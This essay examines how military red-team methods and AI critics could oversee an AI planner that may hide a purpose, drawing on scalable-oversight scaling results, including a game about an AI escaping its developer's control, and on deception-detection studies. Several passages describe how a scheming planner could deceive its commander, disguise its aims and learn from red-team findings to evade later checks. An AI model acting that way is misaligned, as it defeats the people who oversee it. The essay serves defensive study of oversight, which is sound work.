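Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how an overseer's chances change as the system it oversees becomes more capable. Language models played four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. Each model received one Elo score as overseer and another as opponent, based on its results against the other models. An overseer with score G has an expected chance of beating an opponent with score H of

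1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and an overseer 400 points behind has a 9% chance, as in chess.

The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, measured by its Elo on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table shows their estimates for an opponent whose Arena Elo is 400 points above the overseer's.

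| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rose faster with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Overseer's | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify one secret killer among six players | Overseer's | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice harmful changes to a program | Opponent's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system escaping its developer's control | Overseer's | 9.4% |

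Debate's much higher success rate is not directly comparable with those of the other games, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. At a 400-point gap, debate is estimated to give the judge almost no benefit. More encouragingly, on three of the four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters, though each set had only 20 questions. Improving the judge may therefore help even if the debaters improve too.

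The estimates also assume that oversight happens in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one, and every check has to succeed. If each check had an 80% chance of success, three in a row would all succeed 51% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of stages that gave the best result for each game, so a single direct check would do no better and might do worse.

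No two models in the study were 400 points apart. Their general scores ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so the estimates extrapolate beyond the data. The models are also old. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o, and most of the experiments took place between February and April 2025. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how today's models would do.

The wargame was about a fictional AI company, not a battlefield. The company's AI system tried to escape while a monitoring system tried to stop it. A third model narrated events over five rounds and decided whether the escape had succeeded. The 9.4% figure does not show whether a staff could find a hidden purpose in a campaign plan.

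*FormalJudge* (2026) supports the general trend. It tested AI judges on records of other models' work, half of them deceptive, using four sizes of Qwen 2.5. The judges became less accurate as the deceiving model got larger, and smaller judges did worse than larger ones. A method based on formal verification, which uses logic to check whether a record meets stated requirements, had a larger advantage the larger the deceiving model was. A more persuasive military planner might likewise find it hard to get around calculations of bridge loads and fuel, but those calculations would not show why it chose the northern road.

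## How military red teams attack a plan, and their record

In the chess games, the weaker players had to work out for themselves how to question their advisers. Military red teams have handbooks with step-by-step methods for finding flaws in a plan. The handbooks were written for plans made by people, but a red team could apply most of the steps to an AI's plan. The methods are mainly for finding errors and weak assumptions, and only a few help a red team work out what a plan is for.

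Joint Doctrine Note 1-16, issued by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2016, covers the use of red teams in joint planning, analysis and decisions, as Inside Defense reports. The main American planning manual, Joint Publication 5-0, later encouraged commanders to have red teams review plans independently, as Gerber recounts. The British *Red Teaming Handbook* explains the methods, as does *The NATO Alternative Analysis Handbook* (NATO, 2017), which calls much the same practice "alternative analysis". Australia's planning process closely follows that of these allies but leaves out red teaming, according to The Forge, an Australian defence website.

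### A team outside the planning staff

The British handbook recommends about six people for a red team. A team of fewer than four lacks variety, and one of more than eight is hard to run. Some members should know the plan's subject well. Others should be good analysts who don't know it at all, because they may question things that experts take for granted. The team also needs a sponsor, who sets the question and must be ready to act on an unwelcome answer.

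The American doctrine note puts more weight on independence. It calls for a red team separate from the intelligence staff in organisation, location and thinking, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If both groups study the same problem, different people should approve their reports, so that the same institutional habits do not shape both.

Many headquarters lack the time and people for a separate red team, so the 2021 edition of the British handbook shifted its emphasis to a "red team mindset", in which planners routinely apply quick versions of the methods to their own work. This could help staff who are honest but overconfident. It would not help against an AI planner with a hidden purpose, which could criticise its own plan at length without mentioning the radar.

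### Testing assumptions and tracing the argument

In an assumptions review, the team reads the plan and marks every assumption the planner has stated, then looks for unstated ones. Words such as "typically" or "would have to be" often signal these. For each assumption, the team asks how confident the planner is, what evidence supports that confidence, whether the assumption might once have been true but no longer is, and what would happen to the plan if it were false. The team then rates the assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported, and an unsupported assumption requires a change to the plan.

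The British handbook recommends this mainly to counter the habit of applying past experience to a situation it does not fit. In the port example, the northern plan might state that the garrison has food for twelve days. The red team finds that this figure dates from before the siege, when the port held fewer people, and rates it unsupported. The plan might also state that the enemy "would have to" weaken the siege to block the road, which assumes that the enemy has no reserves nearby.

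The team needs only the text for this, but no sentence in the northern plan states the assumption that the radar can be left without its guards. The team would notice it only by comparing every unit's position before and after the operation.

A related method, argument mapping, may do better. The team writes each assumption, factual statement, deduction and conclusion on a separate slip of paper, then works backwards from the final conclusion, linking each slip to whatever it supports. The handbook calls slips that link to nothing "orphans" and treats them as redundant points or as issues that need reconsidering.

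An orphan in an AI planner's plan could also be a sign that the planner has another aim. If the column already has enough troops, the order that moves the radar's guards supports no step in the argument for relieving the port. A careful planner would give a reason for the order, perhaps that the guards must secure the river crossing. The team could then check that claim with the substitution test.

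Argument mapping covers the whole argument, whereas a debate follows one disputed claim at a time. Six people can map the argument for a plan with a hundred supporting claims, but not for one with a million.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, the team assumes that the plan has already failed badly and works out why. It first defines the failure, for instance that the garrison has surrendered. It then lists the immediate causes, usually two to six, and traces each one back. One cause might be that the column came a day late. It was stuck at the river because the bridge could not carry its heaviest vehicles, which the planner had decided to send. The team stops when it reaches a decision that the commander controls, and looks for a way to change it.

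The premortem is meant to find points of failure that a confident staff has stopped looking for. It also suits opaque plans, since the team can trace a failure back to a decision without knowing why the planner made it. The findings depend heavily on how the team defines failure. If failure means losing the port, the team will trace every loss to fuel, bridges or timing, and never to the radar.

A staff worried about a hidden purpose could change the starting point. The team would assume that the column had relieved the port on time and that the commander still regretted approving the plan. One likely reason for regret is that enemy aircraft came through the gap in radar cover. The team would trace this back to the decision to move the guards, the free choice that the staff should examine. Neither handbook includes this version, but it needs no new skills.

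### Appointing someone to object

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In the British handbook, the devil's advocate argues that the plan will fail and explains why. This is preferably someone who had little part in writing the plan. The method is meant to counter optimism.

NATO gives more detailed steps. The advocate studies the main line of reasoning, picks an assumption that looks vulnerable, and checks the evidence for it, including whether deception might be involved. The advocate then looks for evidence that supports a different conclusion and presents the result to the group.

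Suppose the northern planner cites signs of an ambush at the river as a reason to move the radar's guards. The advocate might find that the enemy had faked those signs. But checking the evidence wouldn't reveal why the planner chose it. A planner trying to get the guards moved could cite a genuine report of an ambush and leave out three reports that the river was clear. The advocate would have to find the omitted reports to see the problem.

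Both handbooks warn that devil's advocacy can do harm. If the staff treat the objections as a formality, they may become more confident in a bad plan because it seems to have survived a test. An AI planner increases this danger because it could answer every objection fluently within seconds.

Laboratory experiments give some support to appointing someone to argue against a plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a company's strategy using devil's advocacy, dialectical inquiry or discussion until they reached a consensus. In dialectical inquiry, half of the group builds a second plan on assumptions opposed to those of the first. Both forms of organised disagreement led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their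 decisions more readily and were keener to work together again.

In a 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments, Schwenk found that devil's advocacy worked better than simply taking an expert's recommendation, but found no clear overall difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared three kinds of appointed advocate with people who really disagreed, and found that the sincere dissenters stimulated more and better thinking than any of the three.

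The experiments used case problems in which no proposal had a concealed aim, so the results provide little evidence about detecting one. They do suggest that a staff should look for officers who already doubt a plan before assigning someone to argue against it. The satisfaction scores may also help explain why headquarters adopt these methods and later drop them.

### Two teams before a jury

NATO's Team A/Team B analysis is the military method closest to AI debate. Each team builds the best case it can for one of two competing views and sets out its assumptions, evidence and logic. The teams present their cases to a neutral jury, answer its questions, attack each other's arguments and defend their own. The jury then makes a recommendation.

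NATO reports one use of the method at SHAPE, its headquarters for military operations. Two teams of about 15 people debated whether one of the alliance's commands should join the formal command structure or stay outside it under a separate agreement. The teams received background papers a few days in advance. Each had 45 minutes to present its case, ten minutes to attack the other side's and ten to reply. The jury was made up of the project lead and staff who had not worked on the project. It recommended leaving the command as it was, and SHAPE's chief of staff agreed.

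This shows that a headquarters can run such a contest and act on the result, but nobody tried the alternative, so we cannot tell whether the jury was right. The conditions were also easier than they would be with AI planners, because the jurors were colleagues of the people arguing and probably understood the subject about as well. A jury of officers facing two superhuman planners would be more like the novice in the chess game, who could not judge for himself whether to take the rook. The rules also did not narrow the dispute to one small claim that someone could check.

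In the port example, the obvious debate is over whether to take the northern or the southern road. Two human teams could also debate the northern plan's purpose, with one arguing that the planner chose it only to relieve the port and the other that the planner chose it to expose the radar. The jury could not settle this by checking a bridge, so it would need a way to compare explanations.

### Comparing explanations for a suspicious choice

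The British handbook describes a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. The team writes down several explanations, only one of which can be true, and lists the important evidence. It then marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The explanation with the fewest inconsistencies is the most likely, however much evidence seems to support the others.

The table applies the method to the northern plan, with invented results for two of the further tests that a staff might run.

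| Evidence | Planner weighs all the commander's interests | Planner ignores whatever the order leaves out | Planner wants the radar exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes the northern road, which is one point better | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| It moves the radar's guards, although the column hardly needs them | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| On similar problems, it also strips guards from depots and bridges | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
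| When told to protect the radar, it returns the guards and changes nothing else | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |

The evidence in the first row fits all three explanations, so it cannot help the staff choose between them. A staff that suspected sabotage might still count it as support, a mistake the method is designed to prevent. On these results, the best explanation is that the planner ignores whatever the order leaves out, so the remedy would be to write a better order rather than replace the planner.

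Under the handbook's method, the team also notes every rating that depends on an assumption, and the last column has two. A planner trying to expose the radar might strip other sites to disguise its interest in this one, and it might return the guards once it detected that the staff had noticed. Neither result would then count against a hidden purpose. Counting inconsistencies also ignores their strength, although the handbook allows a double mark for especially strong evidence. Bayes' rule accounts for strength better, but only if the staff can estimate how often each kind of planner would behave as observed.

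### Playing the enemy, and perhaps the planner

A red cell works from the enemy's point of view. The British handbook recommends a small team with expert knowledge of the enemy's politics, economy, society, forces, laws and geography. The team should work apart from the planners and intelligence staff, so it does not know its own side's intentions. It considers the enemy's circumstances, beliefs, motives and values, infers the attitude they would produce, and uses that to predict the enemy's behaviour. NATO suggests that players ask themselves questions in the first person, such as what their peers expect of them and what threats they see.

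The method targets mirroring, the assumption that the enemy thinks the way one's own side does. The handbook's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders considered war with the United States risky and doubted they could win a long one, so the officials concluded that Japan would not attack. But Japan's leaders viewed the risks differently and expected the Americans to negotiate after an attack.

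In the port example, an officer playing the enemy's air commander would look for gaps in the defences and might well notice the unguarded radar. The red cell could find it without asking why the planner left it unguarded. Of the standard methods, this is probably the most likely to expose the fault by itself, provided the enemy's choices are not limited to stopping the column.

NATO notes that role-play can also help staffs understand people who are not enemies, so a team could in principle play the AI planner. One member would pretend to want the radar exposed and write the best plan that both relieved the port and exposed the radar. If the result closely matched the northern plan, the staff would know that the suspicion was at least coherent, though many honest plans would match too.

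Role-play depends on knowing the subject well, which makes a new AI planner hard to play. In CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, a man who had led the enemy side in nine American wargames describes the support he had from teams of military and civilian intelligence experts, who had records of how the enemy trains, fights and makes decisions. There would be no such records for a new AI planner, and the people playing it would be tempted to fall back on mirroring and imagine it as a clever staff officer.

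### An honest planner on one's own side

The British and NATO handbooks attribute most planning faults to ordinary human failings, such as overconfidence, attachment to one's own ideas and pressure to agree. They assume that the planner wants the commander's plan to succeed and will improve it once someone points out the fault. Much of their advice follows from this assumption. NATO tells devil's advocates to attack ideas, not people. The British handbook says that reports should be fair, constructive and impersonal, and that the red team should share its findings with the planners.

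That is good advice for working with colleagues, but it would help a planner with a hidden purpose. The planner could learn from a list of findings which choices had attracted attention, and write the next version to avoid them. A red team examining such a planner should report to the commander first and withhold at least some of its tests from the planner. It might still ask the planner for corrections, but it should then check the whole revised plan, not only the parts it criticised.

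NATO's alternative futures analysis shows how doctrine can lead a team to overlook the choices that matter. The team picks two uncertain factors, such as the weather and who seizes an island first, combines them into four possible futures, and asks how the plan would do in each. NATO planners used this method in place of a traditional wargame to test the defence of Estonia against a fictional country. They found that the plan needed to suppress enemy air defences early in all four futures, that routine aircraft maintenance could become a single point of failure, and that bad weather would weaken their most valuable systems. The participants were pleased with the time they saved and what they learned, but nobody compared the findings with those of an ordinary wargame.

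The rules limit the factors to things outside the commander's control, such as the weather or the enemy, because the aim is not to second-guess superiors. This keeps the discussion useful when the planner is honest. But a hidden purpose would appear in the planner's own decisions about roads and troops, which the rules exclude.

### Warnings that changed nothing

The best first-hand account of a red team reviewing war plans is probably Gerber's, from US Central Command. The team doubted the strength of the Afghan forces and doubted that Assad would fall early. Both doubts proved correct. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

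The planners accepted that things might go as the red team suggested, but this had little effect on the plans. They had no clear process for writing a contingency plan unless someone ordered one. They also had no incentive to make a complicated job harder, and no rule required them to show decision-makers the alternatives.

Two good warnings do not show how reliable the team was. Gerber, who belonged to the team, chose the examples and does not say how many of its objections turned out to be wrong. The team also argued only that the assumptions might fail, which is easier to get right than a prediction. The account is stronger evidence about what happens after a red team reports.

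After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a permanent office to argue against the prevailing assessment. The office still existed in October 2023, when the Hamas attack also came as a surprise. A standing critic may lose influence because everyone expects it to disagree.

A headquarters can also change the test when it dislikes the result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a very large American exercise, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the simulated American fleet with missiles and small boats. The organisers restored the ships and then restricted what the enemy could do, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest. His team was a red cell that found a weakness in how a plan would work, rather than a red team testing the plan's logic. Both kinds of team depend on someone senior accepting the outcome.

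### Judging another side's purpose

In the most relevant cases, analysts tried to work out an aim that someone was hiding. In 1976 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) let outside experts, known as Team B, study the same secret material on Soviet nuclear forces as its own analysts. The panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union sought superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

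The organisers had chosen members known for a darker view of Soviet intentions, and that view affected the panel's reasoning. The panel found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed an advanced way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. It also expected them to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, roughly twice the actual number. Defenders of the exercise point out that the CIA had underestimated Soviet missile building in earlier years, so a challenge was reasonable.

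A red team looking for an AI planner's hidden purpose could easily make the same mistake. It might argue that the planner must be hiding something because the northern plan doesn't mention the radar. But the order didn't mention the radar either, so an honest planner would probably also leave it out, and the omission is hardly evidence. Including some members who expect the planner to be honest would make this mistake less likely.

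American analysts were more careful with a building in the Syrian desert that Israel bombed in September 2007, judging what it was separately from what it was for. They had high confidence that it was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities such a programme would need. A red team could report on the northern plan the same way, with high confidence that the plan exposes the radar and low confidence that the planner intended this.

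Reviewers can also disagree without anyone being able to tell later who judged better. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan where the CIA believed Osama bin Laden was living, a separate group of analysts reviewed the evidence. Estimates of the chance that he was there ran from about 40% to 95%, with the reviewers towards the lower end. He was there, but this single outcome is weak evidence that an analyst who said 95% judged better than one who said 40%, because it favours the first by a factor of only about 2.4.

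### Successes claimed in hindsight

Supporters of red teaming often point to operations that it helped or disasters that it might have prevented. Oren credits red-team analysis with part of the success of the 1989 invasion of Panama, based on an interview with a retired general. He also counts as an example the deception before the 1944 Normandy landings, in which the Allies invented an army to convince German commanders that the main attack would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The planners studied how the Germans saw them, a technique red teams now teach, but they did so to plan a deception rather than to criticise a plan.

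The Normandy case may be more useful as a warning. The British handbook explains that effective deception gives the enemy a story that fits what they already believe. An AI planner with a hidden purpose could deceive its own commander in the same way, by writing a plan that looked exactly like a good plan under doctrine. A red team that checked the plan only against doctrine would find it reassuring.

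The 2003 invasion of Iraq is the usual example of a disaster that red teaming might have prevented. General William Wallace, who led a US Army corps in the invasion, said of the Iraqi forces, "this is not exactly the enemy we war-gamed against". Oren argues that red teams could have corrected the planners' mistaken view of what would bring victory. The British handbook makes a similar argument, citing the Chilcot inquiry, which in 2016 found Britain's planning for the war "wholly inadequate".

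Both arguments are plausible, but they assume leaders would have listened, and Central Command's planners later did not. Britain has since placed a challenge team in an office that advises the defence secretary directly. Modern Civil Service's *Wargaming and red teaming* (2023) describes how the office uses red teams and wargames to test strategies before the government carries them out. Direct access to the defence secretary should make the office's warnings harder to ignore, but the article is a government publication and gives no example of a strategy that changed.

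### The American decline and proposals for a revival

The failures in Iraq led the US Army to found a red-team school at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in 2004. Wallace later headed TRADOC, the Army training command that had created the school, and promoted its work. Within a decade, many major American commands had their own red teams.

The school closed in 2021 with no designated successor. Oren puts the saving at $2.5 million, which the Army spent on other priorities. Many commands kept the red cells that imitate the enemy but dropped the red teams that questioned the commands' own reasoning. In September 2024, a search of the Army's personnel system found 235 posts for trained red-team members across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve. The Army's manual on writing plans and orders mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages.

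Gerber attributes the decline to a shortage of time and resources and to dislike of being challenged. She answers the complaint about delay by arguing that discovering a false assumption after the fighting has begun is worse. That is a fair point about false assumptions, but red teams also spend time challenging sound ones. How much time depends on their false-alarm rate, which nobody has published for war plans.

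In 2026, Gerber and Oren both called for a revival of red teaming, but their proposals differ. Oren wants the Army to reopen its red-team school and place trained members in headquarters from division down to battalion (about 600 soldiers). Existing officers would take the course, so the Army would need few new posts. He also rejects the idea that AI could replace human red teams.

Gerber would keep permanent red teams only at commands that constantly revise high-stakes plans, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific, and send outside reviewers to the others. She would train every planner to test assumptions, starting with as little as two hours in the basic course. Every review of a plan would have to include a check of its main assumptions, with an extra check when events began to diverge from forecasts. She also wants the Pentagon to study which arrangements work best, which is sensible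 because so much of the case rests on anecdotes.

Gerber's proposal to make commanders hear the red team's findings deals most directly with what went wrong at Central Command. American intelligence agencies must already identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why they rejected them. Gerber would apply the same rule to war plans, so that planners could no longer acknowledge a red team's warning and then ignore it.

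Requiring written reasons for rejecting a red team's finding works with human planners partly because they would be embarrassed to sign a bad excuse. An AI planner could write a persuasive reason for rejecting every finding without risking embarrassment. For an opaque plan, the officer who rejects a finding should therefore write the reasons, and the staff should test the red team's proposed change before that officer decides.

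## What AI adds to a human red team

A small red team cannot read and test every claim behind a very large plan. An AI critic could cover much more of it and list possible faults for the team to check, but the list helps only if people can tell real faults from invented ones.

### Planted flaws in summaries and code

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find faults in summaries of stories and articles. In some summaries, the writer had deliberately hidden a flaw. People working alone found it 27% of the time, while people who also saw eight critiques from a language model found it 45% of the time. The writers judged about the same share of criticisms valid with the model's help (71%) as without it (73%).

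Most of the model's critiques pointed out something missing from the summary. That is encouraging for the port example, where the plan leaves out the radar. But a reader can compare a summary with its source, and no source lists everything a military plan should mention. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models could detect problems that they did not describe. An AI critic might therefore rate a plan as poor without being able to name the fault. A red team could use such a rating to decide where to look, but could not treat it as a finding.

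In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, then trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported nonexistent and trivial bugs much more often than people did.

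Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. They invented fewer faults than it did, but more than contractors working without it. The researchers could make CriticGPT list more problems or fewer, but longer lists contained both more real bugs and more false ones. These models are now old, and current ones would probably catch more. The programs were short, and the researchers did not study faults spread across many parts of a program, which more closely resemble the faults to expect in a campaign plan.

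### Five jobs on an opaque plan

An AI critic can list a plan's unstated assumptions, such as that nobody will notice the radar's guards leaving. An officer then has to check each one, as in any assumptions review, by supposing it is false and reworking the steps it affects.

The critic can also check facts, such as the bridge's load limit or the date of the garrison's food count. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, and it was right about 87.7% of them. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people took over the cases where the AI was least confident, and to 91.3% when those people could also see the sources it had found. The quotations from those sources were genuine, but the researchers warned participants that a source might still be unreliable or irrelevant. An officer checking the bridge would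 therefore need to open the survey and see who wrote it, when, and whether it covers the right bridge.

A third job for the AI critic is to propose enemy replies to the plan. For each one, an intelligence officer should check whether the enemy has the units, time and information to carry it out. If the critic finds no dangerous reply, that is weak evidence that none exists.

The critic can also write rival plans for the substitution test, but coherent text may hide unresolved conflicts between aims, as Denzel found with AI drafts at US Forces Japan. Three rival plans for the port might all include relieving it "while maintaining air defence", even though both tasks need the same troops. The staff can expose the conflict by assigning each unit to one task per day. If two aims need the radar's guards on the same day, the commander must choose between those aims. Denzel has seen staffs treat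 a coherent AI recommendation as a substitute for a decision, and he recommends briefing the commander on several AI drafts and where each one breaks down.

Of the critic's jobs, estimating how well the plan serves other aims comes closest to finding a hidden purpose. The critic would score the northern plan and its rivals on how well each exposes the radar, weakens the ally or spares the southern villages. The red team should supply the list of suspected aims it wrote in advance and recalculate a few scores by hand.

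It also has to tell the critic explicitly to look for other aims. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split hard questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure of to people. This helped with some searches and reading tasks, but not with any of the three sets of questions about deception. The smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, but not whether the AI system giving the advice was behaving suspiciously. A critic told to "check the plan" could likewise produce many sensible questions about fuel and bridges but none about the planner's aims.

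A headquarters could test its critic by borrowing the method of McAleese and colleagues. Officers would write some honest plans and some with a planted second aim, then count how often the critic flagged each kind. The test would not show how well the critic performs against a planner that hides its aims better than the officers can, but it would at least give the red team a false-alarm rate.

### A devil's advocate in the discussion

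AI can also help a red team by improving its discussions. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three strangers a hiring problem to solve by online chat. Each member had information the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining it. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat and stepped in when it judged this would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to agree too soon.

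All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI help and 32.6% of those without it. The model had no access to the answer or the members' private information, so it can only have helped the groups use what they already knew. A headquarters has a similar problem if only the air-defence officer knows what the radar covers and only the logistics officer knows that the column has enough troops without its guards.

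The experiment did not separate the effects of the three kinds of help, so the devil's advocate may have contributed little. It also had no trained human facilitator for comparison. The task had a correct answer that the group could work out from its combined information, which may not be true of a plan's purpose.

Rank makes dissent harder in a headquarters. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with one participant playing a junior and three playing seniors. When an AI system raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and the participants' satisfaction improved. In another version, the junior could privately send the AI system an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied. An AI system may therefore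 do more good by arguing its own objections than by passing on a junior officer's anonymously.

An earlier experiment in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) offers a possible reason. One junior participant felt less isolated because of an AI devil's advocate, saying, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another saw no point in the extra effort if the decision stayed the same. The paper's hypothesis is that a little challenge improves decisions but too much overloads the group.

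### AI playing the enemy in exercises

The US Army has begun using AI to produce enemy activity in training. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which 61 students acted as a division staff. One medical officer with little targeting experience ran the headquarters above them with help from a language model. The model wrote intelligence updates, reported damage to enemy units and warned when enemy artillery could mass its fire. By the third day, it was projecting the enemy's order of march, pace and main objectives five days ahead.

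Intelligence reports averaged 20 pages, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. The article presents the added length as greater depth, but it also warns that such reports can be long and shallow. It includes no measure of whether the projections were sensible and no comparison with officers playing the enemy. It also notes that language models in other wargames have tended to escalate more than human experts.

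The projections appeared after the staff had fed the model's own summaries back into it. This kept the story consistent, but an enemy unit that the model invented on the first day could have passed as fact by the third. A red cell reviewing a real plan should trace every enemy unit to a source outside the model.

Corson and Kuemmerlein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a more limited use in the final exercise of the Army's civil affairs course. AI drafts hostile news articles, social media posts and signs that enemy agents are preparing sabotage, and people decide what to release. The model also tracks consequences, so organisers can ask, for example, which of the next day's meetings an assassination would cancel. A red cell could ask a similar question about the port, such as which later movements would fail if the enemy destroyed the bridge on day two. Staff could check the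 answer against the plan's timetable.

In a review, the red team must find the plan's actual weak points, which is harder than playing an enemy convincing enough to make students think in training. Neither exercise tested whether the model could find such weak points, and neither gave it an opaque plan to attack. Like a human red cell, an AI one should be free to pursue any enemy aim, not only stopping the column.

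### Trusting the critic too much

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A red team that over-relies on its AI critic might reject a sound plan because the critic invented a fault, or approve a bad one because the critic found nothing.

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so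 the error rate is not that of a real product. The result does show how people can trust an adviser too much after a good start, and they might trust an AI critic too much after it raises ten good objections about bridges.

Opaque plans probably make over-reliance worse. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another medical review, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, and explanations do not reliably prevent this. This is a particular danger for planners who use AI for unfamiliar subjects, as Chapa and Cantu observed students doing.

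What the AI shows people also affects how much it helps them. Jain and colleagues compared several versions of their fact-checker on the cases where it was least confident. When people saw only its search results and quotations, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on cases the AI had judged correctly and did not change significantly on cases it had got wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, their accuracy reached about 85% where the AI was right but fell below that of unaided people where it was wrong. An AI critic should therefore present its evidence, such as the bridge survey, before its conclusion that the column will be stuck at the river.

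This advice may not hold for long. After practice, the participants' unaided accuracy across the whole set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing them the evidence then stopped helping, and showing them verdicts with confidence scores made them less accurate. Spreading an analysis out doesn't necessarily make people think harder, either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), AI-written analyses did not significantly change people's accuracy or their reliance on AI advice, whether shown one at a time or all together.

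A critic can also mislead a team with true objections by influencing what the team examines. Contractors who received CriticGPT's critiques often kept or deleted its comments, but less often added their own. A red team given twelve objections about fuel and timing might spend the day sorting them and never ask about the radar.

Long lists of objections also tire the people who check them. Suppose a critic makes 200 objections, ten of which identify real faults, and an officer needs half an hour to check each objection. Six officers sharing the work would need about 17 hours each. If they gave up after 60 objections in random order, they would have found, on average, only three of the ten faults. They could start with the objections that point to the most serious faults, if true, and those that are quickest to check. Sorting by the critic's confidence may not help, because in the deception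 tests of Xu and colleagues the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

### Who should look first

A red team could form its own view before reading the AI critique, or save time by starting with the critique. Research on anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgments towards it, favours forming a view first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people made estimates after seeing a suggested number either before or after the relevant information. On the study's scale, 0 means that people repeated the suggestion and 1 means that their estimates were as far from it as the true value was. The average was 0.51 when the suggestion came first and 0.68 when it came after the information, so seeing the information first reduced the pull but did not remove it.

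A trial with doctors gives some support to the opposite order, with the AI consulted first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to work with them. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%, those who first answered alone scored 82%, and doctors without AI scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who started with the AI scored about nine percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

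The AI alone scored about 90%, so doctors who followed it closely would usually benefit. A red team can't assume the same of an AI critic looking for hidden purposes, particularly if the critic shares a blind spot with the planner. Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion may also protect judgments that are already right. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI help and 37.2% without it, and correct first answers rarely became wrong after they saw the AI's suggestion. But GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%, so the doctors also failed to adopt many correct suggestions.

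The AI can be anchored as well. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A critic that reads the red team's notes might repeat the team's suspicions, and the team could mistake this for confirmation.

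The red team and the critic should therefore start separately. The team does not need to read the whole plan first, which might be impossible. It could look at the main free choices and write down which other aims they might serve. The critic would work without seeing those notes. The team would then read the critic's evidence before its verdicts. Chapa and Cantu recommend that planners compare their own analysis with the AI's at every stage, though they did not test this.

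The team should not drop an objection just because only the people or only the AI raised it. In the deception tests, Xu and colleagues found that people were better at detecting social manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at detecting technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine work. An officer might doubt the planner's account of the radar's guards, while the AI critic might pick out their transfer order from among 400 ordinary ones.

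## When planners with similar training make the same mistake

An AI critic can catch only the mistakes it does not make itself. Suppose the northern and southern planners learned from the same outdated survey, which overstates how much weight the bridge on the northern road can carry. The southern planner will search the northern plan for weak points, but it will not dispute the bridge, because it also expects the bridge to hold. A debate focuses on points where the two sides disagree, so the judge might rule on fuel or timing and never hear about the bridge.

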